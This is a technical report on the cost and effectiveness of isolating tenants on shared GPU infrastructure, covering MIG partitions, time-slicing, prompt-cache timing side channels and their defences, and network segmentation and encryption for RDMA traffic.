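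The replay was also a hard test because about three-quarters of the requests were for a 4g.40gb or a whole GPU, which leaves a scheduler few choices. Placing each job on the fullest GPU that could take it did almost as well as one rival method designed to limit fragmentation. Careful placement probably helps most where many tenants run small jobs of different sizes.

### Running one job across several instances

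Flex-MIG, a system by Kim and colleagues, permanently divides every 40 GB A100 into seven of the smallest instances, one of which has double memory so that no memory goes unused. A job that needs five compute slices runs as a distributed job across five instances, which can be on different GPUs in the same server.

The instances then have to exchange data, and NVIDIA doesn't support direct transfers between them over NVLink or the server's PCIe bus. Flex-MIG passes the data through the server's main memory instead. This required a change to NCCL, NVIDIA's library for collective operations, which otherwise identifies two instances on one GPU as the same device and stops.

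Kim and colleagues compared Flex-MIG with a conventional set-up that gives each job one instance and changes the layout of the GPUs as needed. Flex-MIG finished the same list of jobs up to 17% sooner, equivalent to about 20% more work per hour. In the training tests, jobs waited 11% less on average but took about 4% longer to run because of the data exchange. When the mix included inference, run times were 7 to 10% longer in most scenarios.

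The gain came mainly from using scattered slices. In the conventional set-up, large jobs often waited even though enough slices were free, because those slices were split between two GPUs. This delay was about 15% of the total time needed to finish the list when most jobs were large, and 4% when most were small.

These results come from a simulator that Kim and colleagues calibrated on one server with two A100s. They lengthened every simulated run by 6% to match the real machine, where jobs in separate instances slowed each other down slightly. The test jobs were image models and small language models. Flex-MIG isn't meant for jobs that already fill a GPU.

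Kim and colleagues spread each job evenly over a server's GPUs because that ran fastest. On a cluster with many tenants, this would have a security drawback, because a job spread over two GPUs would share both with other tenants' jobs.

### Changing the layout of a GPU in use

An operator can add an instance in free space while others are running. In Denneman's test, 3g instances started on GPUs that were already running a 4g instance. Merging or splitting existing instances requires stopping the jobs in them first. The usual management software for Kubernetes requires the whole GPU to be idle, and Kim and colleagues measured 100 to 120 seconds from the request until the GPU was ready again. Saving and reloading their small models added a few seconds each.

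Waiting for jobs to finish can waste far more than the change itself. The loss, in slice-minutes, is:

**loss = free slices × minutes until the last job ends + 7 × minutes to reconfigure**

Suppose five compute slices are free and a job on the other two has 40 minutes left. If the operator keeps the five slices empty until that job ends, the loss is 5 × 40 + 7 × 2 = 214 slice-minutes, or about half an hour of the whole GPU. If it is a training job, stopping it and restarting it later would avoid most of this loss. A service answering users is harder to interrupt, and Kim and colleagues ruled out interrupting inference in their comparison.

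Planned changes to the partitions take little time. NVIDIA suggests running seven instances for light inference by day and one large instance for training at night. Two changes of two minutes each take up about 0.3% of the day, provided the daytime jobs end on schedule.

Newer chips are easier to partition in some ways, but partitioning can still leave capacity idle. NVIDIA's *Supported MIG Profiles* lists the H100, H200 and B200 with the same seven compute slices and eight memory slices as the A100, so two 3g instances still leave one compute slice idle. The B200's slices are larger, and its smallest instance has about 23 GB of memory, so more models fit in it. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell has four compute slices and four memory slices. Two half-size instances fill it exactly, but a job that needs three slices must take all four.

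Older GPUs had to be reset to switch on MIG mode, but those from the Hopper generation onwards (including the H100) don't. Software can now create partitions as jobs arrive. Kubernetes' *MIG (Multi-Instance GPU)* describes a driver that does this and removes each partition after use. The feature is still in alpha and off by default, and an operator who turns it on can't use MPS or the driver's own GPU health checks.

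GPUs in MIG mode also form a separate pool. They are poorly suited to large training jobs because their instances have no direct links to each other. Setting some aside for small jobs therefore divides the cluster, which risks leaving capacity idle.

### When an instance is a strong enough boundary

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) and *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) both found that a tenant in one instance can infer some of what is running in another, including which language model. NVIDIA acknowledged both findings but told the *PAGE404* researchers that it did not consider theirs a security issue, partly because the leaked information is coarse. The researchers dispute part of that reasoning.

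MIG is therefore a reasonable boundary between teams in one company, or between customers who would lose little if a neighbour learned when they were busy and which model they were running. It protects users from each other's crashes and stops one from taking another's memory bandwidth. NVIDIA also lets an operator assign each instance to a separate virtual machine with its own copy of the driver, which strengthens the boundary because tenants share less software than they would in containers.

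Tenants who compete with each other need more separation than MIG provides, as does any tenant whose choice of model or pattern of use is confidential. Tenants with a whole GPU each don't share a chip, but they still share the server, so those who must learn nothing about each other need separate servers. Owners of the largest models gain nothing from MIG because those models need many GPUs.

Each stronger level of isolation takes several times as much hardware. If 100 tenants each need one small instance, they fit on 15 GPUs with MIG. They need 100 GPUs if each must have its own chip, and 800 if each must have its own eight-GPU server. Using MIG only among tenants who trust one another, on servers reserved for their group, avoids much of the extra hardware and keeps any leak within the group.

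## Limits on time-slicing and on shared prompt caches

Many GPUs don't support MIG, and even a small MIG instance wastes capacity on a program that is idle most of the day. Operators can instead use time-slicing, which lets several programs take turns on the whole chip. They can also let customers of one AI model reuse each other's computation through a shared prompt cache. Both kinds of sharing save hardware but weaken the separation between tenants, so operators may limit them.

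### How programs take turns on a GPU

Each program on an NVIDIA GPU normally has its own context, which holds the state of its work. Under time-slicing, the GPU runs one context for a set interval, then pauses it and switches to the next. It saves the paused program's registers and other on-chip working data, and restores the next program's. Data in the GPU's main memory, such as a model's weights, stays where it is, so all the programs have to fit in memory together even though only one runs at a time.

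Switching a GPU from one program to another takes about 100 microseconds, according to *Towards Efficient and Practical GPU Multitasking in the Era of LLM* (Xing, Qiao and colleagues, 2025). If each turn lasted 2 milliseconds, for example, switching would take about 5% of the time. Turns of 10 milliseconds would cut that to 1%, but each program would wait longer for its turn.

To set up time-slicing in Kubernetes, an operator declares that one GPU counts as, say, four "replicas", and the scheduler gives each replica to a different container. The replicas exist only for scheduling, and according to NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes*, there is no memory or fault isolation between them. A container can take more than a quarter of the memory, which can leave the others short. The GPU divides its time equally between processes, not containers, so a tenant can get a larger share by starting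 more processes. NVIDIA's monitoring exporter can't attribute GPU activity to individual containers in this mode, which makes such a tenant harder to spot.

Even without memory isolation, tenants can't simply read each other's data, because each process normally has its own address space. Xing and colleagues also argue that time-slicing isolates faults, since an error in one context crashes only the program that owns it. They and NVIDIA are probably referring to different faults. A bad memory access may stop only one program, but a fault that forces a GPU reset stops all of them. Xing and colleagues still see an open problem in side channels, through which one tenant infers another's secrets from timing or contention.

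NVIDIA's MPS runs programs at once on different compute units, which avoids the switching time and uses more of the chip when each program is small. But it merges the programs into a single context, so it lacks MIG's protection against crashes in other programs and is a poor choice for tenants who don't trust each other.

A third method adds a software quota layer, which intercepts each program's calls to the GPU driver and blocks or delays calls that exceed the program's limits. In *GPU-Virt-Bench*, VG and PS (2025) measured two such layers, the open-source HAMi-core and their own BUD-FCSP, on a 40 GB A100.

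| Measurement | No quota layer | HAMi-core | BUD-FCSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to launch a kernel (one unit of GPU work) | 4.2 µs | 15.3 µs | 8.7 µs |
| Time to allocate memory | 12.5 µs | 45.2 µs | 28.3 µs |
| Throughput lost | 0% | 18.5% | 9.2% |
| Slowdown from an aggressive neighbour, in tests with four tenants | Not reported | 24.3% | 12.1% |

Slower launches have little effect on performance when kernels are long, because the CPU can prepare the next kernel while the GPU is busy. They slow down programs that run many short kernels more, as well as language models that allocate memory as their answers grow.

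VG and PS used synthetic programs and compared their own product with a rival, so losses in a real service might be quite different. Both layers passed a test of whether one container could read data that another had written, but that is a basic check. HAMi-core runs as a library inside the tenant's own container, so it guards better against accidental overuse than against a tenant who tries to get around it.

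### What a ban on sharing costs

Researchers rarely study a ban on GPU sharing as a security control. Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in Cloud*, found that earlier surveys left the trade-off between security and serving throughput "largely unaddressed". The best available guide to the losses from a ban is the saving from sharing, which a ban gives up.

If *k* light jobs could share one GPU and each must now have its own, the hardware requirement rises by a factor of up to *k*. Both compute time and memory limit *k*:

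**jobs per GPU = the smaller of (target busy share ÷ each job's busy share) and (GPU memory ÷ each job's memory), both rounded down**

Suppose an operator has 60 jobs that are each busy 15% of the time, and wants no GPU to be more than 75% busy so that jobs don't queue for long. Compute time then allows five jobs per GPU. On 80 GB GPUs, the result of a ban depends heavily on memory:

| Memory each job needs | Jobs that fit in memory | Jobs per GPU | GPUs with sharing | GPUs under a ban |
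|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GB | 8 | 5 | 12 | 60 |
| 25 GB | 3 | 3 | 20 | 60 |
| 45 GB | 1 | 1 | 60 | 60 |

The ban on time-slicing means the smallest jobs need five times as much hardware, while the largest need no more than before. The smaller jobs do run faster, because they no longer compete for a GPU. When three independent jobs share one, at least one of the other two is busy 28% of the time from any given job's perspective. With five jobs, that rises to 48%.

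Alibaba's experience suggests how much sharing can save in practice. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines the company's online marketplace, where customers send prompts to hundreds of language models. About 94% of the models received only 1.35% of the requests, yet they occupied 17.7% of some 30,000 GPUs. The models' weights averaged 25 GB, so only two or three models fitted on one GPU.

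Their system, Aegaeon, gets around the memory limit by keeping idle models in the server's main memory and swapping them in when needed. It can interrupt a model in the middle of an answer:

1. It copies the model's intermediate data for that answer to main memory.
2. It loads the next model's weights onto the GPU.
3. It brings back the next model's own intermediate data and continues that model's answers.

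Interrupting answers lets more models share a GPU, because each answer takes a long time. Xiang and colleagues calculated that if each model receives 0.037 requests per second and takes about 17 seconds to answer, around 46 of every 100 models will be busy at any moment. A system that waited for answers to finish would need a GPU for each busy model, so it could serve only about two models per GPU.

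Restarting the serving software for a model with 13 billion parameters took up to 26.9 seconds. Aegaeon keeps the software running and changes only the model, often copying the next model's weights in advance. Switches then took less than a second, and about half were almost instant. In one test, 16 GPUs served 70 models while meeting at least 90% of the deadlines, which were 10 seconds for the first token and 0.1 seconds for each later token.

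By sharing GPUs in production, Alibaba cut the number it needed for a group of 47 models by 82%, from 1,192 to 213. Average GPU utilisation rose from 13–34% to 48%. If a ban on sharing forced Alibaba back to the old arrangement, it would need 5.6 times as many GPUs for these models.

Few operators would lose that much, because these models had little traffic, and a popular model that keeps its GPUs busy gains almost nothing from sharing. Aegaeon's advantage also depended on lenient deadlines for responding to users. When Xiang and colleagues cut those deadlines to a fifth, Aegaeon no longer beat a simpler system that put at most two models on each GPU.

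A ban may also be unnecessary for a service like this one, because Alibaba's own software runs the models and customers send only prompts. The weaknesses of time-slicing matter more when tenants run their own code on the GPU.

### Limits short of a ban

An operator can allow sharing only within one tenant. Each tenant's GPU count then rounds up separately:

**GPUs needed = sum over tenants of (tenant's jobs ÷ jobs per GPU, rounded up)**

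The 60 jobs that need 25 GB each fit on 20 GPUs if any three can share. If only jobs from the same tenant can share, the operator needs 24 GPUs for 12 tenants with five jobs each, and 30 GPUs for 30 tenants with two jobs each. With 60 tenants and one job each, it needs 60 GPUs, the same as under a ban on sharing. Each tenant's spare capacity also becomes a separate reserve, as in the pooling calculation for dedicated hardware.

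Xing and colleagues suggest giving each tenant a MIG instance and letting that tenant's own programs take turns inside it. NVIDIA's GPU Operator supports this. However, the newer driver covered by Kubernetes' *Time-slicing* accepts a time-slicing setting for a MIG instance without any error and then ignores it, so operators using that driver have to use MPS within the instance instead.

Operators can also cap the number of programs on each GPU. With a cap of two, the 25 GB jobs need 30 GPUs instead of 20, and the 10 GB jobs need 30 instead of 12. The cap reduces how many tenants a crash or memory shortage can affect, but it doesn't improve the separation between the two tenants sharing a GPU. Setting the number of replicas to two doesn't fully enforce the cap, because each container can still start any number of processes.

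The strictest form of sharing clears one tenant's data from the GPU before the next tenant's turn. The loss depends on how long each turn lasts:

**share of time lost = switch time ÷ (switch time + turn length)**

Overwriting 80 GB of memory to clear it would take about 0.04 seconds at 2 terabytes per second, but reloading the next tenant's data takes much longer. Xiang and colleagues calculate that the 26 GB of weights in a 13-billion-parameter model need at least 0.81 seconds to cross a 32 GB-per-second link from main memory. Confidential computing can slow that transfer further. If clearing and reloading take 0.85 seconds in total, each turn has to last nearly 8 seconds to keep the loss to 10%. Ordinary time-slicing, with turns of a few milliseconds, would leave almost no time for useful work.

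Users may not notice such long turns if the service buffers the output. Xiang and colleagues give an example with three models that each produce a token every 25 milliseconds, for users who expect one every 100 milliseconds. Each model runs for 3 seconds and each switch takes 1 second, so a full round takes 12 seconds. Each model produces 120 tokens per round, which is the rate users expect, but the GPU spends a quarter of its time switching.

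When Aegaeon switches between models, it frees memory by resetting a pointer, which leaves the old data in place until something overwrites it. It also loads the next model while the current one is still running. An operator that required data to be cleared between models would have to give up this early loading and would lose most of the near-instant switches as a result.

### How a prompt cache can reveal another customer's text

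Tenants can also share computation without running any code of their own. A language model first processes the whole prompt, in a stage called prefill, and computes numbers known as keys and values for each token. It then uses them to generate the answer one token at a time. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as an application's instructions, a document or the conversation so far. A prompt cache stores the keys and values for that text so that later prompts that begin with it can skip that part of prefill.

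A prompt gets its first token sooner if its opening is already in the cache, and an attacker can use the difference to test guesses about other users' prompts. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support tool that puts each customer's name and account number at the start of the prompt. An attacker sends prompts with different names and times the replies. A fast reply suggests that someone else's prompt began the same way, so the attacker extends that guess.

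Earlier attacks in research settings recovered text with success rates of 89 to 99%, according to figures collected in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025). These attacks took roughly 110 to 310 requests per recovered token.

Pennas and colleagues found that the time difference the attack relies on grew with the length of the shared text and the size of the model. It shrank on faster GPUs and disappeared under heavy load, because queueing delays hid it. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, also found that length mattered. Across a range of loads, their probes almost always detected a shared passage of 16,384 tokens but could not detect one of 2,048. Heavy load is weak protection, though, because an attacker can wait until traffic drops.

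Sun and Xiao report that an audit found caches shared between users on 7 of 17 commercial AI services. Providers have since restricted sharing to within a single account, such as an organisation or project. Many services therefore already accept the performance loss from separate caches.

### The cost of separate caches

Separating caches means that the model sometimes has to process text that another tenant's cache already holds. On average, for each request:

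**extra prefill work = lost cross-tenant hit rate × cost of the repeated prefix**

Separating prompt caches by tenant loses a hit only when a request matches text that another tenant has cached and its own tenant has not. Suppose 40% of requests begin with a 2,000-token document that only another tenant has cached. Separation then adds an average of 0.4 × 2,000 = 800 prefill tokens per request. If the service previously processed an average of 3,200 prefill tokens per request, its prefill work rises by 25%.

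Chu and colleagues measured how often text recurred in three public datasets. If their rates are shares of all prompt tokens and don't overlap, the extra prefill work is the rate between users divided by the share of tokens that matched nothing:

| Dataset | Reuse within a user | Reuse between users | Extra prefill if each user has a separate cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiturn Chat | 31.47% | 9.45% | 16% |
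| ShareGPT V3 | 7.06% | 25.49% | 38% |
| Prompt Multitasks | 0% | 63.10% | 171% |

The last column is calculated rather than measured, and it covers only prefill. If prefill takes 30% of a service's GPU time, 38% more prefill adds 11% to the total and cuts throughput by about 10%. The calculation also leaves out a smaller loss that occurs because separate caches hold several copies of the same text, so they fill up sooner and discard entries that tenants could have reused.

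Sun and Xiao measured how much throughput was lost by separating prompt caches by account, using two single-GPU servers running a model with 8 billion parameters. The loss was 5.5% when customers mostly reused their own text and 19.8% when different accounts often used the same documents. The servers only processed prompts (prefill), so a service that also generated full answers would lose less.

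In Chu and colleagues' tests, giving each user a separate cache lengthened the wait for the first token by 2 to 9% with a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8 to 39% with a 70-billion-parameter one. Larger models take longer to process each token, so repeating that work adds more delay.

### Sharing some text, or hiding the time difference

Chu and colleagues' own system, SafeKV, shares only text that it judges harmless. It treats every new cache entry as private, then checks it in the background:

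1. Simple rules look for patterns such as email addresses and phone numbers.
2. A small language model looks for less obvious personal details.
3. The main model checks the uncertain cases, fewer than 8% of requests, against the earlier conversation.

SafeKV shares an entry only after it passes, and makes it private again if the pattern of use looks like an attack.

In tests on eight GPUs, SafeKV's selective sharing had 1.36 to 2.66 times the throughput of separate caches for each user, so full separation reduced throughput by 26 to 62%. This loss is far larger than the one Sun and Xiao measured, probably because Chu and colleagues used larger models, separated individual users instead of accounts, and included a workload where every prompt began with the same 8,000 or so tokens. SafeKV's protection is incomplete. In just over 94% of trials on average, it stopped attackers from telling whether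 a sensitive prompt was in the cache.

CacheSolidarity, by Pennas and colleagues, detects when several users reuse the same passage in a suspicious way and stops sharing beyond that point, without trying to judge the text itself. It does this only when an attacker could measure the time difference that caching creates. Compared with separate caches for each user, it reused up to 70% more cached text and cut response times by up to 30%. Those are best cases, so the gains for a typical service should be smaller.

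*Mirage* (2026) criticises systems that classify text, because honest users still lose the benefit of sharing any passage marked as sensitive. It keeps such text in the shared cache and disguises the timing only when it detects probing. Sun and Xiao warn that if a system waits for signs of an attack, the first probe may be all the attacker needs. One fast reply can show that someone has used a particular document. Detection is more useful against attempts to recover an unknown prompt, which take hundreds of guesses.

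Sun and Xiao's system, Isonomy, lets every request use the shared cache but delays the reply. It estimates when the first token would have been ready without another user's cached text, adds a small random variation, and holds the token until then. The GPU still skips the repeated work, so throughput was 1.6 to 2.3% below that of full sharing. An attacker's ability to detect a match, on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (certainty), fell from as much as 0.98 to at most 0.07.

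On eight servers, this typically made requests that matched the cache wait 0.28 seconds longer for their first token. The loss of throughput may grow with scale. Sun and Xiao estimate it at 14 to 15% on a simulated cluster of 4,096 servers, where there is more text to reuse and the system has to decline more matches.

Isonomy also assumes that attackers can't detect a match from its effect on other requests in the queue. Sun and Xiao found no such effect in the commercial services of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but researchers have exploited it in laboratory set-ups. An operator with a small private cluster would need to test its own system for the effect.

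Isonomy protects requests within the same account, which separation by account does not. This helps companies that resell access, because all their customers may use one account and could otherwise probe each other's prompts. Isonomy also limits what a thief can learn with a stolen access key.

Some services can keep most of the benefit with a simpler rule. In Sun and Xiao's workload where customers mostly reused their own text, 89% of the reusable tokens came from earlier in the same conversation, so even a separate cache for every conversation would preserve most of the benefit. The operator can also let customers share a cached copy of the fixed instructions it adds to every prompt. An attacker learns nothing about any particular customer from a match on those instructions, because every customer's prompt contains them. When Chu and colleagues tested prompts with long common instructions,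 sharing only the instructions worked slightly better than SafeKV.

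## Segmenting and encrypting the network between servers

Tenants with their own servers usually still share the network that connects those servers. An operator can divide that network into zones and block traffic between them (segmentation), or create many small zones and allow only listed connections (microsegmentation). It can also encrypt the traffic so that someone who taps a cable can't read it. The amount of useful work lost depends mainly on whether these controls slow communication between GPUs.

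### Why training depends on east-west traffic

In large training runs, GPUs often add up their gradients with a ring all-reduce. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, describe how it works:

1. The *n* GPUs form a logical ring, and each divides its gradients into *n* chunks.
2. Each GPU sends a chunk to the next GPU, which adds its own values. After *n* − 1 rounds, each GPU holds the complete sum for one chunk.
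3. The GPUs pass the finished chunks around the ring for another *n* − 1 rounds, until all of them have every sum.

Each GPU sends 1/*n* of the data in each round, so:

**data sent by each GPU = 2(n − 1)/n × size of the gradients**

Each GPU in the ring sends 1.75 times the size of the gradients with 8 GPUs and almost exactly twice their size with 1,024. A model with 8 billion parameters and two-byte gradients has 16 GB of gradients, so each GPU in a large ring sends about 32 GB per training step. At 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s), this takes 0.64 seconds. GPUs in the same server usually combine their gradients over NVLink first, which reduces the amount that crosses the network.

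Delay matters as well as bandwidth, because each round has to wait for the one before:

**time for a ring all-reduce ≈ 2(n − 1) × delay per round + data sent ÷ bandwidth**

A ring all-reduce across 1,024 GPUs takes 2,046 rounds. A check that adds 1 microsecond to each round delays the whole operation by about 2 milliseconds, and one that adds 50 microseconds delays it by about 100 milliseconds. For small messages on big clusters, communication libraries can use tree-shaped patterns that need far fewer rounds.

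The traffic also arrives in bursts. Cisco, which sells data-centre networks, notes that collective operations make all the GPUs start sending at once, at full speed. A filter that can handle the average load may therefore be too slow for the bursts. On Ethernet, a slow filter can also delay other jobs. *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training At Scale* (2026) describes Priority Flow Control, which pauses a whole class of traffic on a link when buffers are nearly full, whichever job the packets belong to.

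Inference can depend on the same network. Some services process prompts on one server and generate answers on another, sending the attention keys and values from the first to the second by RDMA.

### Why a host firewall doesn't see RDMA

*Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (Friese, Eleliemy and colleagues, 2025) describes the two stages in which a program sets up RDMA. The program first requests an endpoint on the network card from the operating system. It then sends commands straight to the card, which reads and writes memory without involving the operating system again. The operating system can refuse to create the endpoint, but the packets that follow bypass any firewall running in it.

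*RoCE BALBOA* (Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues, 2025) lists this bypass among RDMA's main security problems, along with the lack of built-in encryption. Researchers have also shown that attackers can hijack existing RDMA connections.

An operator could replace RDMA between GPUs with ordinary TCP connections, which a host firewall can filter. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on older 40 Gb/s cards. TCP reached 21.6 Gb/s and RDMA reached 37.2 Gb/s. The delay was 8.95 microseconds with TCP and 0.74 microseconds with RDMA. Giving up RDMA reduced bandwidth by 42%, far more than most of the alternatives below.

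Packets are still visible outside the server. RoCE v2, the usual form of RDMA on Ethernet, puts its data in standard UDP/IP packets, and *The Life of a Token* (2026) notes that ordinary tools can inspect them. Switches and network cards can therefore enforce rules that the operating system can't.

### Switch rules and virtual networks

A switch's hardware checks each packet's header against a table of rules while it decides where to send the packet, so a rule normally adds little delay and uses no bandwidth. But the table sits in fast, expensive memory with a fixed number of entries, and a policy that lists individual pairs of machines can fill it.

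Virtual networks need fewer rules because each packet carries a network number, and the switch only has to check whether the destination belongs to that network. Traditional VLANs allow about 4,000 networks, while VXLAN, which wraps each packet in extra headers, allows about 16 million. These headers add about 50 bytes, or roughly 1.2%, to an RDMA packet carrying 4,096 bytes of data.

Friese and colleagues tested this kind of isolation on Slingshot, HPE's supercomputer network. The network card tags each packet with a virtual network number, and the switch drops packets addressed to a card outside that network. The existing software controlled access to each virtual network by checking user IDs, which a tenant can change inside a container. The researchers instead tied access to the container's network namespace, which the tenant can't change.

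Throughput and delay stayed within 1% of the unprotected figures, which was no more than the normal variation between runs. The median wait for a job to start rose by 3.5% when jobs arrived gradually and by 1.6% when 500 arrived at once. The test used two servers without GPUs.

Watson, Kawafi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services*, repeated this test on Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer with NVIDIA GPUs. With isolation on or off, small messages between two servers took about 3.11 microseconds and large ones reached the network's full 200 Gb/s. The isolation also worked as intended. Two containers lost contact when the researchers changed one's network number, and a third container couldn't join using a victim's credentials.

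Running the test in Kubernetes added 0.89 microseconds compared with running it directly on the servers, even with isolation off. Watson and colleagues attribute this to packets crossing a namespace boundary. That explanation is doubtful, since RDMA data bypasses the operating system and Friese and colleagues saw no such difference.

These are the best available measurements of segmentation on an AI network, but both teams included HPE staff and measured traffic between pairs of endpoints. Nobody appears to have published the effect of microsegmentation on collective operations or a full training run on a GPU fabric, the high-speed network that joins GPU servers. Watson and colleagues also served a large language model from two servers at about three times the throughput of their centre's standard set-up, but the two set-ups used different software, so the gain isn't an effect of isolation.

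A cluster can reach its limit on isolated containers before it runs out of network numbers. On Isambard-AI, each network card has only three hardware resource pools available to users, and each isolated container takes one of them.

### Partition keys on InfiniBand

InfiniBand, a network technology designed for supercomputers, has its own form of virtual network. Every packet carries a 16-bit partition key, and the receiving card drops the packet if the key doesn't match one in its table. Switches can make the same check. One bit of the key marks a member as full or limited, and two limited members can't exchange packets. Many tenants can therefore share a storage server without reaching one another if the server is a full member and the tenants are limited members.

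The key is part of the standard packet, so partitioning takes no extra bandwidth, and checking the key should add almost no delay. The size of the table on each card or switch port limits how many partitions a machine can join. A central program, the subnet manager, fills in these tables, so anyone who controls it can change the partitions.

Partition keys and virtual networks control which machines can communicate, but not which files a storage server returns or which commands a management server accepts.

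### Network cards that run their own policy

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors and operating system, so an attacker who takes over the server doesn't automatically control the card. The DPU can apply rules to RDMA traffic. Each packet passes through a series of rule tables, which can drop it, rewrite it or send it to the card's processors for closer inspection. The tables have limited space, and packets that go to the processors take much longer.

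NVIDIA advertises full-speed packet processing for its BlueField-3 DPU. *XenoFlow* (2025) tested a version with 100 Gb/s ports by redirecting requests to DNS servers. With only two entries in its main table, the card came close to full speed when packets carried more than 1,024 bytes of data, and fell further short with smaller packets. Training traffic consists mostly of large packets, so its loss could be small. However, a security policy would need many more than two rules, and the card would also have to process RDMA, which this test did not include.

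Programmable network cards can also inspect the contents of packets. Heer and colleagues used reconfigurable chips to build an open-source RDMA card that does this with a machine-learning model. The inspection runs beside the main data path, so packets don't have to wait for it. The card handles 100 Gb/s, a quarter of the speed of many current GPU network cards.

### Host software and inspecting firewalls

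Operators usually enforce the most detailed rules in software on each server. Cilium, a common choice for Kubernetes, uses eBPF, which runs small checking programs inside the Linux kernel. It identifies workloads by label instead of address, so a rule still applies when a container moves to another server. Cisco (2026) describes a laboratory system in which one such rule lets a chatbot send requests to a shared model gateway but not to the gateway's administrative pages.

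These checks use processor time and delay ordinary traffic, but they don't act on RDMA traffic, so they neither slow nor protect a GPU fabric. Memory limits the number of rules, and every new combination of labels adds entries that each server has to store.

An inspecting firewall goes further by tracking each connection and examining its contents. All the traffic has to pass through it, which is practical at the edge of a cluster but not between GPU servers. A server with eight 400 Gb/s cards can send 3.2 terabits per second (Tb/s), and 128 such servers can send about 410 Tb/s. A firewall must also be able to parse the protocol it inspects, but RDMA packets contain pieces of memory, with no file names or web requests to check.

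### From lost bandwidth to longer training steps

The effect of lost bandwidth on a training step depends on exposed communication, the share *f* of step time in which the GPUs wait for the network and do nothing else. If a control reduces bandwidth by a fraction *x*, that waiting time grows to *f* ÷ (1 − *x*):

**new step time ÷ old step time = 1 − f + f/(1 − x)**

With *f* = 0.2, a 10% loss of bandwidth gives 0.8 + 0.2 ÷ 0.9 = 1.022, so the step takes 2.2% longer. A 50% loss gives 0.8 + 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2, so the step takes 20% longer and throughput falls by 16.7%.

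| Share of the step spent waiting for the network | 10% less bandwidth | 50% less bandwidth | 90% less bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6% longer | 5% longer | 45% longer |
| 0.2 | 2.2% longer | 20% longer | 180% longer |
| 0.4 | 4.4% longer | 40% longer | 360% longer |

If *f* is 0.2, replacing RDMA with TCP in the test by Bångsbo and colleagues would make the step about 14% longer, before counting the extra delay.

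The formula gives a minimum, because training software also exchanges data in the background while the GPUs calculate. Suppose this background communication takes a share *h* of the original step and already fills all the time available for it. Any slowdown then makes the GPUs wait, which adds *h* × *x* ÷ (1 − *x*) to the result. With *f* = 0.2 and *h* = 0.3, a 10% loss of bandwidth makes the step 5.6% longer instead of 2.2%, and a 50% loss makes it 50% longer instead of 20%.

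An operator can find the right figure for a job by limiting its bandwidth on purpose and timing the steps. If the steps take a fraction *r* longer, then:

**effective exposed share = r × (1 − x) ÷ x**

If halving the bandwidth makes steps take 30% longer, the effective share is 0.3. The test should cut bandwidth by about as much as the operator expects to lose, because a small loss may not slow steps even when a large one would.

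One slow link can slow the whole job, because a ring moves data only as fast as its slowest connection. For example, a job might run on 32 servers, half of them on each side of a firewall that can pass 1 Tb/s in each direction. Each server has eight 400 Gb/s cards, and the job runs one ring through each set of cards. Only eight connections cross the firewall in each direction, but at full speed they would carry 3.2 Tb/s, more than three times what the firewall can pass. All 256 GPUs then exchange data at 31% of full speed, and if *f* is 0.2, every step takes 44% longer.

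### Encrypting traffic between servers

Segmentation doesn't protect data from someone who taps a cable or controls a switch. Several kinds of encryption do, and they differ in where they run:

- MACsec encrypts each link separately. As Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* points out, each device along the path decrypts the traffic, so the operator has to trust all of them. If only the cards at the two ends take part and the switches just forward the encrypted packets, this problem doesn't arise.
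- IPsec encrypts packets at the sending end and decrypts them at the receiving end, so switches in between can't read the contents. Each pair of machines needs its own keys. If 1,024 network cards all communicate with one another, each card needs keys for 1,023 others in both directions.
- PSP, a protocol from Google, also protects traffic from end to end. The receiving card calculates each key from a master key and a number in the packet, so it doesn't have to store a key for every connection.
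- Ultra Ethernet, a newer standard for AI networks, has its own encryption called TSS. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ultra Ethernet Security (UET‑TSS) Tailored For AI And HPC* presents full speed as a design goal, not a measured result.

The encryption has to run in the network card or switch. *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs* (Inavolu and Hasan, 2026) explains that TLS, which protects web traffic, and the Linux kernel's IPsec can't encrypt RDMA because the data never reaches them. Software encryption is slow even for ordinary traffic. *A Comprehensive Survey on SmartNICs* (2024) cites a test in which a BlueField card ran IPsec about ten times faster in hardware than in software.

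Encryption also makes packets longer. MACsec adds up to 32 bytes, which is less than 1% of an RDMA packet carrying 4,096 bytes of data. If packets carried 256 bytes, the extra 32 bytes would cut maximum throughput by nearly 9%.

Recent hardware can run MACsec at close to full speed on a single link. Cano Aguilera, Rubio Garcia and colleagues (2026) reached 196 Gb/s with commodity hardware in *First Demonstration of 200 Gbps Regime Line-Rate Quantum-Secure MACsec Optical Links*. NVIDIA employees took part, so the result isn't independent of the vendor. The test covered only one link and no collective operations. Inavolu and Hasan claim full speed for MACsec on RDMA traffic but give no measurements. Their design copies data through the DPU's memory and builds the RDMA packets in software there, so something other than the encryption hardware may limit its speed.

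Results for IPsec are patchier. NVIDIA's *DOCA SDK Documentation* warns that bandwidth may be limited on two older products, the BlueField-2 and ConnectX-6 Dx, when an application uses 100 Gb/s or more and much of that is IPsec traffic. A ConnectX-6 Dx user described such a limit in a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *CX6-DX Crypto enable card IPsec full offload performance*. Throughput stayed at 58 Gb/s on a 100 Gb/s port, no matter how many processor cores the user assigned. If the card caused this and RDMA traffic slowed by the same proportion, a job with *f* = 0.2 would take about 14% longer per step. But one user's unresolved problem is weak evidence of what a well-configured card can do.

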